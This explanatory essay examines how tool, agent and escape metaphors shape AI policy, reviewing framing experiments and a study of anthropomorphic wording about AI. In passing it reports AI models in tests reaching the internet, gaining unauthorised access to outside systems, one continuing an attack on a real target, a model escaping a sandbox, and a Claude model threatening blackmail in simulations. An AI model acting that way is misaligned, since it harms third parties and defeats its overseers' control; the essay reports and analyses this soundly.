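# How tool, agent and escape metaphors shape public and policy choices about AI safety

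## What a metaphor does, and the three at issue

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and people constantly use metaphors to talk about artificial intelligence (AI). Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 of them for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, from "brain" and "black box" to "slave" and "societal pollutant". Two of these, "tool" and "agent", appear in most arguments about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A third metaphor, AI as something confined that may escape, is not on the list, but by the summer of 2026 it was in headlines and in the announcement of a bill in Congress. Each of the three suggests who is to blame when something goes wrong and what a government should do about it.

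### One sentence, taken apart

Researchers call the thing a metaphor describes the target and the thing used to describe it the source, according to the entry on metaphor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In "love is a journey", love is the target and the journey is the source. The lovers correspond to travellers, their quarrels to bumps in the road, and a stalled relationship to a dead end. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that such pairings organise thought as well as speech.

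An entailment is a conclusion that a metaphor invites about the target because it is true of the source. In *Considerations on the nature of metaphorical meaning*, Wallington, Agerri and colleagues describe a program that interprets metaphors by drawing inferences within the source and transferring only the conclusion to the target, so the two need not match part for part. A reader of "the model escaped its cage" doesn't have to decide what in a computer network corresponds to the bars. The reader pictures an animal out of its cage, knows that it wanted to get out, and may apply that belief to the model without noticing.

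Compare the sentence with a bare report. The AI company Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), wrote that Claude models under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. "The model escaped its cage" adds at least this:

- there was an enclosure, and it was shut;
- its keepers built it to hold this captive;
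- the captive wanted to be outside;
- it got out by its own strength or cunning;
- it is now outside and no longer inside;
- it is dangerous at large, so someone should catch it and mend the cage.

Any of these may be true of a given event, but the bare report contains none of them. In Anthropic's account, the first and third were false, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open and no model deliberately tried to escape. The fifth is the oddest, because an escaped tiger is no longer in its cage, whereas a model that sends commands across a network can still be running on the same machine. Writers who use the word may not intend any of this.

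### Analogy, frame and technical term

An analogy also compares two things, but its author usually spells out the comparison and uses it to explain something. A teacher who describes an electric circuit as plumbing will say that the pump stands for the battery and the valve for the switch, and the pupil can then test whether what holds for water also holds for current. Maas makes a similar distinction but uses the two words more or less interchangeably, reasoning that people process both in similar ways. The distinction still has some use in policy arguments, because a critic can dispute a stated mapping point by point, whereas readers of a metaphor supply the mapping themselves and may supply different ones.

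A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its causes, risks or remedies over others. Metaphor is one of several ways to frame an issue. A frame can also work without metaphor: patients may judge the same operation differently if a surgeon gives the odds of survival as 90 per cent rather than the odds of death as 10 per cent.

A technical term has a fixed meaning within a field, whatever image it came from. Programmers use "sandbox" to mean a restricted environment for running code that might do damage, without thinking of sand. But the words around a term can make it figurative again. The phrase "escaped its sandbox" suggests that the restricted environment held a captive.

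"Agent" is a technical term in two fields and an everyday comparison with a person, and it is often hard to tell which sense a speaker means. In computer science, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on its environment in accordance with an objective function, a formal statement of what counts as success. The system repeatedly takes in the state of its surroundings, selects an action, carries it out and takes in the result. The definition does not require desires or a self, and read loosely, it would include a thermostat.

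In law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees with another, the principal, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for exceeding their authority. Software cannot consent, and a court cannot punish it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, according to which a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent".

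In the third, everyday meaning, an agent is someone who has aims and acts on them. The three meanings are easy to confuse. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents in computer science are "tools or instruments that augment our capacity", while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. An engineer can therefore call a program an agent and mean that it is a tool.

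### Tool, agent, escape

The tool metaphor presents AI as an instrument whose makers and users are responsible for its effects. When Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, he argued that parents can sue the manufacturer if a defective toy car injures their child, and that AI should be no different. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims over the harm they cause (Josh Hawley's office, 2025, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses the word more broadly, for "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". On that basis, the essay argues for resilience to accidents and misuse, and against drastic measures that assume a superintelligent machine would be difficult to control.

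Tools go wrong in two ways. In what Riedl and Desai call the errant tool problem, a system does something its user did not intend. For example, a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, which its user presumably did not want. In the bad tool problem, the system does what a malicious user intends. A faulty tool suggests the need for product rules, while a misused one suggests duties and penalties for the user. Both views can hide harm that occurs before there is a product. Maas makes this objection to treating AI systems as products, and it has some force, since the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

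In the agent metaphor, the AI system itself pursues goals and chooses the means. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is "not just another tool. It is an agent" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said that people decide what to do with an ordinary knife, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". Congressman Ted Lieu made the point more modestly in July 2026, describing a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions".

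The agent metaphor treats a system as having goals, so the obvious remedies are to get the goals right, monitor how the system pursues them, and settle who answers for the result. It also raises the question of whose side the system is on, which does not arise for a tool. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The system has not malfunctioned, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The metaphor's implications for accountability are less clear. It may lead to stricter duties for whoever deploys the agent, or to the question Harari put to the leaders at Davos, whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons.

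The escape metaphor presents AI as something confined that may get out. Ted Lieu's office announced the AI Kill Switch Act in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which cites an OpenAI model that "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face", a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Two weeks later, Lieu's website carried an article titled *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), and within days The Washington Post published *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Readers who accept that AI is caged will readily think of remedies such as stronger cages, alarms, and ways to recapture or kill whatever gets out.

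The genie metaphor resembles the caged animal, except that the proverbial genie cannot be put back, so it supports a different conclusion. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) concludes that kill switches, export controls and pauses in research are "all futile", and that the best remaining course is to give defenders the strongest models available. The essay does rest this conclusion on facts about the world, chiefly that capable models are free to download and that national rules stop at the border. In the body of the essay, the genie mostly stands for a servant that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, as Dionysus did for King Midas. That use belongs with the agent metaphor because it is a claim about goals.

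People can also use different metaphors to argue for a single remedy. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supported the same kill switch bill with a tool metaphor, the car, remarking that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast".

### Moving opinion and reasoning well

Does a metaphor change what people believe or support? And does it help them reason correctly about the thing described? Critics of AI metaphors often run these together. The Fortune columnist Kamal Ahmed objected to "going rogue" and "escape" in *'Going rogue'* (2026), warning that if the public thinks AI agents act autonomously, human responsibility for them "dissipates". That is a prediction about opinion. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of readers the same story in different words, and Ahmed reports no such test. Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of the agents in Anthropic's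 incidents that they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is a claim about what happened inside the tests, and only the records of the tests can settle it. ("Exactly" is generous: by Anthropic's account, one model recognised that its target was real and carried on attacking.)

A metaphor can do either job without the other. The plumbing metaphor helps pupils predict currents but has probably never changed a vote. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training images. Maas notes critics' reply that current models store no such copies. If the critics are right, the phrase could still persuade a judge. Similarly, an experiment showing that the word "escaped" raises support for regulation would not show whether the regulation is a good idea.

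Maas holds that, in a sense, a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems right about the metaphor as a whole but too lenient about the claims within it. For example, "the captive wanted to get out" is either true or false of a particular system, provided someone has first defined what "wanted" would mean for a machine.

An entailment check lists what a metaphor implies, compares each implication with the evidence, and notes which remedies the metaphor brings to mind and which it hides. The computer "virus" is an easy first case because the facts are not in dispute.

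| True of a biological virus | True of a computer virus? |
|---|---|
| It uses its host to copy itself | Yes. It inserts its code into other programs or files and runs when they run |
| It spreads by contact between hosts | Yes, through shared files, drives and networks |
| Isolating the host slows the spread | Yes. Disconnecting the machine works |
| A host that recovers often has some immunity | No. A cleaned machine with the same flaw can catch it again that afternoon |
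| It evolved, and has no author | No. Somebody wrote it, usually for a reason |

The virus metaphor brings to mind hygiene, quarantine and vaccination, which are good remedies for an office worker deciding whether to open an attachment. It makes two others easy to overlook, prosecuting the virus's author and making the software company repair the flaw, and a legislator deciding whom to hold liable needs to consider those too. The same metaphor can therefore pass the check for one purpose and fail it for another, so whoever applies the check has to specify the purpose.

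### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Experiments assign readers to different wordings at random, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the wording. But readers usually see only one short text and answer minutes later. Surveys record what large numbers of people believe and which words they choose for themselves, but not whether the words shaped their beliefs or they chose words that fit what they already believed. Historical cases involve real laws and decades of use, but we can't observe what legislators would have done with another metaphor, and sometimes the phrase caught on only after the decision. Observations of AI systems don't measure public opinion, so they bear only on the second question. Test records can show whether a model did what a metaphor implies, but only for that model in that setting.

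Experimenters commonly report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Suppose readers of a report that uses the word "escaped" rate their support for regulation at an average of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, readers of a plain report average 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The difference, d, is then 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the first group would score higher than one from the second about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Small effects can matter across a whole electorate, but they are hard to detect. A researcher would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of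 detecting this one at the usual significance threshold.

A study that finds nothing is therefore ambiguous: there may be no effect, or there may have been too few participants. The ambiguity matters in this field, because well-known results have failed to hold up. Early experiments suggested that holding a warm cup leads people to judge others as "warmer", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a number of later studies could not reproduce effects of this kind. A Bayes factor helps here. It is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the other is:

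$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data fit "an effect" ten times better than "no effect". A value of one tenth means the reverse, which is positive evidence that the metaphor did nothing, and a value near 1 means the data don't clearly favor either. The value depends on how large an effect the researcher assumed. Someone who expected a huge effect and found a tiny one may report strong support for "no effect", when assuming a smaller effect would have given a less decisive result.

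## Experiments on metaphor and policy opinion outside AI

According to Lakoff and Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory, people understand abstract subjects through more concrete ones, and everyday phrases reflect this. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a paper on vaccine metaphors, gives the example "She shot down all my arguments". Someone who thinks of argument as war will suppose that the point is to win. Likewise, someone who thinks of a recession as a storm may expect to wait it out, while someone who thinks of it as a disease may expect the government to find a cure.

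The metaphors people use are weak evidence of how they think. People say they "shot down" an argument without picturing a gun, and a linguist who infers the thought from the phrase has no independent way to check the inference. A better test is to change the metaphor, keep the facts the same, and see whether readers reach different conclusions. Researchers have run dozens of such experiments since 2000, and the best known are about crime in a fictional city.

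### Crime in Addison

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop the spread, for instance by teaching better hygiene. If people reason through metaphors, then calling crime a beast should make them favour police and prisons, and calling it a virus should make them favour social reform.

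In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other described it as a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement and reform without knowing which version each student had read. Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers after the beast version and 56 per cent after the virus version.

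In a second experiment, the two versions of the report differed by only one word. One opened with "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other used "virus" instead of "beast". The gap hardly changed, with 71 per cent for "beast" and 54 per cent for "virus".

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran two further experiments on how the metaphor works. One tested whether "beast" simply brings hunting and cages to mind, whatever the subject. People supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without either word, and the gap between the two groups vanished (64 per cent against 65). It also vanished in the other experiment, where the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, although the word was then freshest in readers' minds. They concluded that an early metaphor influences how people read what follows. For example, the report says that Addison once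 had "no obvious vulnerabilities" and that its "defense systems have weakened", which could describe a town open to attack or a body open to infection.

Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them. When the students were asked to underline the part of the report that mattered most, 3 per cent chose the metaphor and most chose the statistics.

People rarely invent policies from nothing, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave readers a list. It offered more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform with after-school programmes, and expanded welfare with job creation. Two of the three experiments added a fifth option, neighbourhood watch programmes with more community outreach. The researchers counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement. Across the three experiments and 939 people, 42 per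 cent of beast readers ranked an enforcement option first, against 31 per cent of virus readers. Readers who could no longer recall the metaphor were as likely as the others to choose an option that fitted it. (Forgetting a word a minute later doesn't prove that a reader never noticed it.)

In a later paper, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, put the effect sizes of the two five-option experiments at .17 and .15. The measure is Cohen's *w*, which suits counts of people choosing between categories:

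$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

Here χ² measures how far the observed counts differ from those expected if the metaphor made no difference, and N is the number of people. By convention, a *w* of .1 is small and .3 is medium. Sorting the answers of all 939 people into two categories, enforcement and reform, gives a *w* of about .12.

In the 2013 list experiments, the share of people choosing enforcement, across metaphors, was 19 per cent in the first experiment, 76 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point to the added fifth option and a more conservative set of participants. Those factors could explain why the first experiment differed from the other two, but the second and third used the same report and the same five options. The main difference in procedure was that people dragged their choices into a box in one and reordered a list in the other.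 The 37-point difference between these two experiments, whatever its cause, was much larger than the metaphor's 11-point effect.

### Four experiments without an effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought that comparing only the beast and virus versions was not enough, because either metaphor, or both, could cause a difference between readers. They added a third version, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the later phrases that might reinforce a metaphor, for example changing "in good shape" to "secure". In two of their four experiments, they asked people to rank the policies before reading the report as well as after.

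The first experiment was in Dutch and about the real city of Almere, while the other three were in English and used Addison again. After exclusions, the first three had between 252 and 259 participants each and the fourth had 1,026. None of them found an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. In the fourth, Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 (two reform policies at the top of the ranking) to 2 (two enforcement policies). The averages were 1.05 for beast, 1.09 for virus and 1.10 for problem, so the beast readers, if anything, favored enforcement least.

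People's answers changed after they read the report, whichever version they read. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. This is the largest effect in the paper, but it is hard to interpret. The first ranking concerned crime in the country's ten largest cities, while the second concerned one city where crime had just risen sharply, and people may reasonably want more police in the second case. No group ranked the policies twice without reading a report in between, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from reading and how much from the changed question.

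The null result is also less decisive than it looks. Steen and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth was large enough to detect a conventionally small effect, but not a tiny one. In that experiment, 53 per cent of beast readers and 55 per cent of virus readers picked enforcement as their first choice, and the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 2013 gap of 11 points, but just about compatible with a gap of 4 or 5 points in the predicted direction.

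### The disputed fifth option

The main issue in the 2015 reply was the neighbourhood watch option. A group of 35 people rated each policy in 2011 on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 100 (all enforcement), and neighbourhood watch averaged 59, slightly on the enforcement side. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the exercise with 242 people in 2014, it averaged 37, while the other four policies barely moved. They suggest that news about race and policing in 2013 and 2014 may have changed how Americans thought about such schemes. The option had always been hard to rate because it combined neighbourhood watches with "community outreach" and left people to decide which half to rate.

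Steen and colleagues had used the old coding, which counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform instead. They pooled 526 people from a new experiment of their own with the participants in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had read the beast or virus version of the original report. Under the new coding, 34.0 per cent of beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of virus readers. The gap was about 5 points in each experiment. Under the old coding, the same data had suggested that the virus metaphor made people more inclined to enforcement.

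The researchers had good grounds for recoding the option, because they had asked people at the time what it meant. But by their own account, they found the pattern by re-analysing the data, not by predicting it in advance. A plain comparison of 34.0 and 29.6 per cent is not statistically significant (*p* is about .16). The paper's significant result comes from a model that a stepwise procedure selected from many candidate predictors. That model lets the metaphor affect men and women differently. The significant estimate is for women, and the estimate for men is almost exactly zero.

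In the uncoded answers, metaphor affected which of the five policies people chose (*w* = .14, *p* = .003). Only neighbourhood watch clearly differed in popularity, as the first choice of 32 per cent of virus readers and 20 per cent of beast readers. Expanding welfare and creating jobs was somewhat more popular among beast readers, although the theory associates that policy with the virus metaphor.

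A further experiment, with 521 participants, avoided the problem by offering only street patrols and education reform. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor (*p* = .039). This is the clearest evidence in the reply, because nobody disputes which option matches which metaphor.

| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
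|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, list of policies | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, first choices, old coding | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, pooled data, new coding | 876 | 34% | 30% |
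| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

(The fourth and fifth rows overlap, because 350 people appear in both.)

The 2015 paper also objects to the neutral version. When 248 people rated how severe each description made crime seem, "problem" averaged 58 out of 100, while "beast" and "virus" averaged 80 and 78. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors for severity, but people found it a much more common way of speaking. Swapping a metaphor for a plain word therefore changes several things at once, and an experimenter can't be sure which one mattered. This objection is right, and it also limits the original claim. Without an agreed baseline, the crime studies can show that one metaphor has a different effect from another, but not that either has a different effect from plain speech.

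A German replication had mixed results. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave 115 students and graduates a translation of the first 2011 report. They found the predicted difference at *p* = .034, using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and so halves the *p* value. This test left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2011 paper and marks it successful, a verdict taken from the abstract. The entry does not include the work of Steen and colleagues, which followed up the 2013 paper.

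Describing crime as a beast rather than a virus probably moves a few people in a hundred towards enforcement, at least among Americans who answer online questionnaires. The 17- and 18-point gaps found in 2011 look like overestimates, or like an effect that appears only when people are asked for their own ideas. The most quoted conclusion, that the metaphors created bigger differences than those between Democrats and Republicans, has held up least well. In the two-option experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times that between the metaphors.

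These experiments test whether a metaphor changes opinion. They can't show whether it helps people reason correctly, because Addison is an invented city and nobody knows which policy would work there. The closest evidence in these papers is a real case that Thibodeau and Boroditsky take from the criminal justice scholar George Kelling. Police looking for a serial rapist kept information secret to trap him. He attacked 11 girls over 15 months, and a public warning might have protected some of them. Kelling blamed the metaphor of policing as a hunt. That is plausible, but detectives also have ordinary reasons to keep a trap secret, and one case can't show which explains the secrecy.

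### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by Thibodeau, cites three that compare metaphorical with literal messages. The oldest, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found an average correlation of .07 between metaphor and attitude change, or a Cohen's *d* of about 0.14. A 2018 meta-analysis by Van Stee found .09, or a *d* of about 0.18. The third, from 2019, is the most useful here because it covers only political topics.

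The meta-analysis pooled 91 studies from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, and included dissertations and conference papers as well as journal articles. The average effect was a *d* of 0.11 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). For comparison, Flusberg and colleagues cite an average of 0.26 for attribute framing, such as describing an operation by its survival rate instead of its death rate.

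The average combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. In 55 studies, researchers changed a few metaphorical words, for instance by describing the euro crisis with "under fire" and "casualties". These metaphorical-words frames had an average effect of 0.04. In the other 36, a comparison organised the whole text, as when a news story treats an election as a contest of strategy, with or without military vocabulary. These metaphorical-concepts frames had an average effect of 0.22.

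Some of the 0.22, perhaps most of it, may reflect what the stories reported and left out rather than their metaphors. The meta-analysis classified a frame as metaphorical if its name compared politics with something else, so the "game frame" counted and the "issue frame" didn't. But a story that covers an election as a race reports who is ahead and who is gaining, while a story about the issues reports what the candidates would do, so their readers learn different facts. The 0.22 is therefore weak evidence that metaphor works best when it shapes a whole story. The 0.04 is a better guide to the effect of changing a word in a headline.

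Effects also varied with what researchers measured. They averaged 0.29 for beliefs, such as how serious a threat is or who is to blame, and 0.10 for attitudes, such as support for a policy. The average for intentions, such as whether to vote, was also 0.10, but it came from only ten studies and was not statistically significant. The gap between beliefs and attitudes was wider in the studies that changed only words, where effects averaged 0.27 for beliefs and 0.03 for attitudes. Someone can come to see a danger as more serious without changing their mind about what to do. However, the 0.27 average comes from 16 studies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.48.

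Metaphorical-concepts frames also had about half as much effect for science or education topics (0.11) as for other topics (0.23), which is a reason to be cautious about applying the larger figure to a technology.

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find something, so an average of published results can be too high. The 2019 meta-analysis checked for this in several ways, with mixed results:

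- Smaller studies reported larger effects, according to two different tests. This is what one would expect if small studies that found nothing had stayed in the drawer.
- A third method, which estimates how many studies are missing, found only one, and adding it left the average at 0.11.
- The distribution of *p* values gave no sign that researchers had reworked their data until something became significant.
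- Studies in journals averaged 0.13 and those published elsewhere 0.05, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

The true average is probably somewhat below 0.11. The studies' results also varied much more than chance would produce, so the average combines quite different effects.

The meta-analysis excluded experiments that had no plain-language version as a baseline. This ruled out the crime studies of 2011 and 2013, and the meta-analysis named the 2011 paper as an example. It included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues, so its average omits the best-known positive result but includes the best-known challenge to it. The exclusion is partly justified because the two designs measure different quantities. If "beast" pushes readers one way from plain language and "virus" pushes them the other, the gap between the metaphors will be larger than the effect of either.

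### From *d* to points of support

A *d* of 0.04 means little to someone who wants to know whether a bill will pass. To convert it, suppose that everyone has a position on a scale from strong opposition to strong support, that these positions follow a bell curve, and that people back the policy if they are above some threshold. A metaphor that works on everyone equally slides the whole curve along by *d* standard deviations. If a share p₀ supported the policy before, the share afterwards is

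$$p_1 = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) + d\right)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the operation. When support starts at 50 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero and the new share is just Φ(*d*). For a *d* of 0.11 that is 54.4 per cent, a gain of 4.4 points.

| Frame | *d* | Support starting at 50% | Support starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
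| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 51.6% | 81.1% |
| All metaphorical frames | 0.11 | 54.4% | 82.9% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 58.7% | 85.6% |

The gains are largest at 50 per cent because more people are close to the threshold there than at any other level. Near 50 per cent, each 0.01 of *d* adds about 0.4 of a percentage point. The conversion assumes that the effect lasts until the vote and that nobody hears a rival metaphor before then, so the table's estimates are generous.

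The same formula can be reversed to put the crime results on a common scale. The first two experiments of 2011 correspond to a *d* of 0.4 to 0.5, the list experiments of 2013 to about 0.3, and the two-option experiment of 2015 to about 0.2. These experiments all compare one metaphor with another, so their effects should be larger than the 0.04 for verbal metaphor compared with literal language, but not ten times larger.

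An effect of 0.04 is also nearly undetectable in a single study. A study would need about 9,800 people in each group, more than a quarter of the meta-analysis's total sample, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If an experiment of ordinary size reports a significant effect from one metaphorical word, either the metaphor was unusually powerful or the result was due to chance.

### Longer and harsher metaphors

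Defenders of the theory can reply that one word in one paragraph is a poor imitation of public life, where metaphors are repeated and speakers build on them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky make this point themselves, noting that they designed their report to test one word, not to produce the largest possible effect.

Direct tests give little support to the idea that repeating a metaphor strengthens its effect. *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) describes two experiments, with 354 and 361 participants, in which people read crime reports with anywhere from zero to several sentences describing crime as a virus or a beast. They then rated how well various policies would work. If repetition mattered, more of these sentences should have raised the ratings of policies that matched the metaphor. In one experiment, ratings tended in that direction after the researchers controlled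 for political affiliation, while in the other the only trend was for policies that did not match.

Flusberg's group got a clearer result in another experiment, described in their review, by extending the metaphor into the answers. People read that Democrats and Republicans were either "playing political theater" or "fighting a battle", then chose between two ways of changing Washington. The option that fitted the metaphor had an advantage of 7.8 percentage points when the options were in plain language, and 13.4 points when they continued the metaphor by offering to "close the curtain" on the saga or "bring a truce" to the war. Some of the increase may come from people picking the answer that sounds like the question. But politicians do much the same when they name a bill after the danger it addresses, so the result may apply to real campaigns even if it is weak evidence about reasoning.

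The metaphors used in experiments may also be milder than those in real debates. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies, in which researchers either analysed speeches and newspapers to infer how metaphors affected the audience or measured people's responses experimentally. The text analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, whereas the experimenters found weaker and less consistent effects. The text analysts also studied more negative and extreme metaphors, taken from real debates. Experiments may therefore underestimate the effects of metaphor by using mild examples, or text analysts may overestimate them because they don't measure the audience's responses. The second explanation seems stronger, since a method that doesn't measure opinion can't show that a metaphor had no effect on it.

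Extreme metaphors can also backfire. Flusberg and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hart in which a message about "a plague of immigrants swarming into the country" made readers more favourable to immigration. Readers may have disliked the speaker, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the effect from what the metaphor implies.

Newer work on other subjects fits the meta-analysis's pattern that beliefs change more easily than policy preferences. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* describes two experiments that presented loan fraud as an "enemy", a "virus" or an "issue". In the second, people who had never encountered such fraud judged it more severe when they read about an enemy than when they read about an issue. The wording had no detectable effect on support for policies against fraud (*p* = .66), but people who had encountered the fraud gave action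 against it a higher priority.

Framing without metaphor also gives uneven results. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on subjects such as pensions and welfare, found clear effects in about 30 per cent of studies, no effects in 9 per cent, and mixed results in most of the rest. In one of the studies with clear effects, a message about the need for pension reform cut opposition to a higher retirement age from 38.3 to 33.4 per cent. In another, 70 per cent of people changed their initial opinion of a universal basic income after reading an estimate of how it would affect poverty and their own household's income.

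## Experiments that describe AI as a tool or as an agent

Changing a few metaphorical words barely affects opinion on most political subjects, but AI could be an exception. People have lifelong experience of crime and taxes, but few know how a language model works, so they have less knowledge to check a writer's description against. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested critics' long-standing warning that anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or traits to a system, misleads the public about what AI can do.

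### The same facts in different words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared 815 Americans' views before and after they read a packet of articles about AI. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and none had a computing degree or had taken an AI course. Four of the five packets formed two matched pairs. One pair was about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the other was about recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon suggests next. The researchers took the texts from published explainers, news features and company pages, then wrote two versions with the same content.

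| Subject | Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems | "smart engines which make predictions" | "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" |

Hou and colleagues made two kinds of edit. One replaced verbs associated with people, such as "thinks about", with verbs such as "processes". The other changed who acts, so that AI "is crafting content" in one version and "is being used" to craft it in the other. They call these two versions "AI as agent" and "AI as instrument or tool". The experiment therefore comes close to testing the two metaphors directly, although it mostly varies the grammar instead of telling readers that AI is an agent or a tool.

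Before and after reading, people answered five groups of questions. In one, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. In another, they rated how much they agreed that humans might lose control of AI, for instance by becoming unable to turn it off. The other three covered whether AI would match or replace human doctors, teachers and experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society.

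This produced 13 measures. With the two technologies pooled, 12 of them favoured no effect of wording, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. (By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.) The result for the remaining measure, whether AI will equal human teachers, was inconclusive.

The fifth packet tested whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind at all. Its 97 readers got unedited extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an executive. In the table of main results, a high number in the first column is evidence that wording had no effect, while a high number in the second is evidence that the danger packet changed people's answers.

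| Measure | Wording: evidence for no effect | Danger packet: evidence for a change |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 6.67 | 0.21 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.36 | 0.31 |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.32 | 0.45 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 0.68 |
| Replacement of human work (combined) | 9.17 | 0.14 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 7.96 | 36.87 |
| AI's impact on society | 8.21 | 147,324 |

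Among readers of the danger packet, the average view of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Readers of the other packets became slightly more positive on both.

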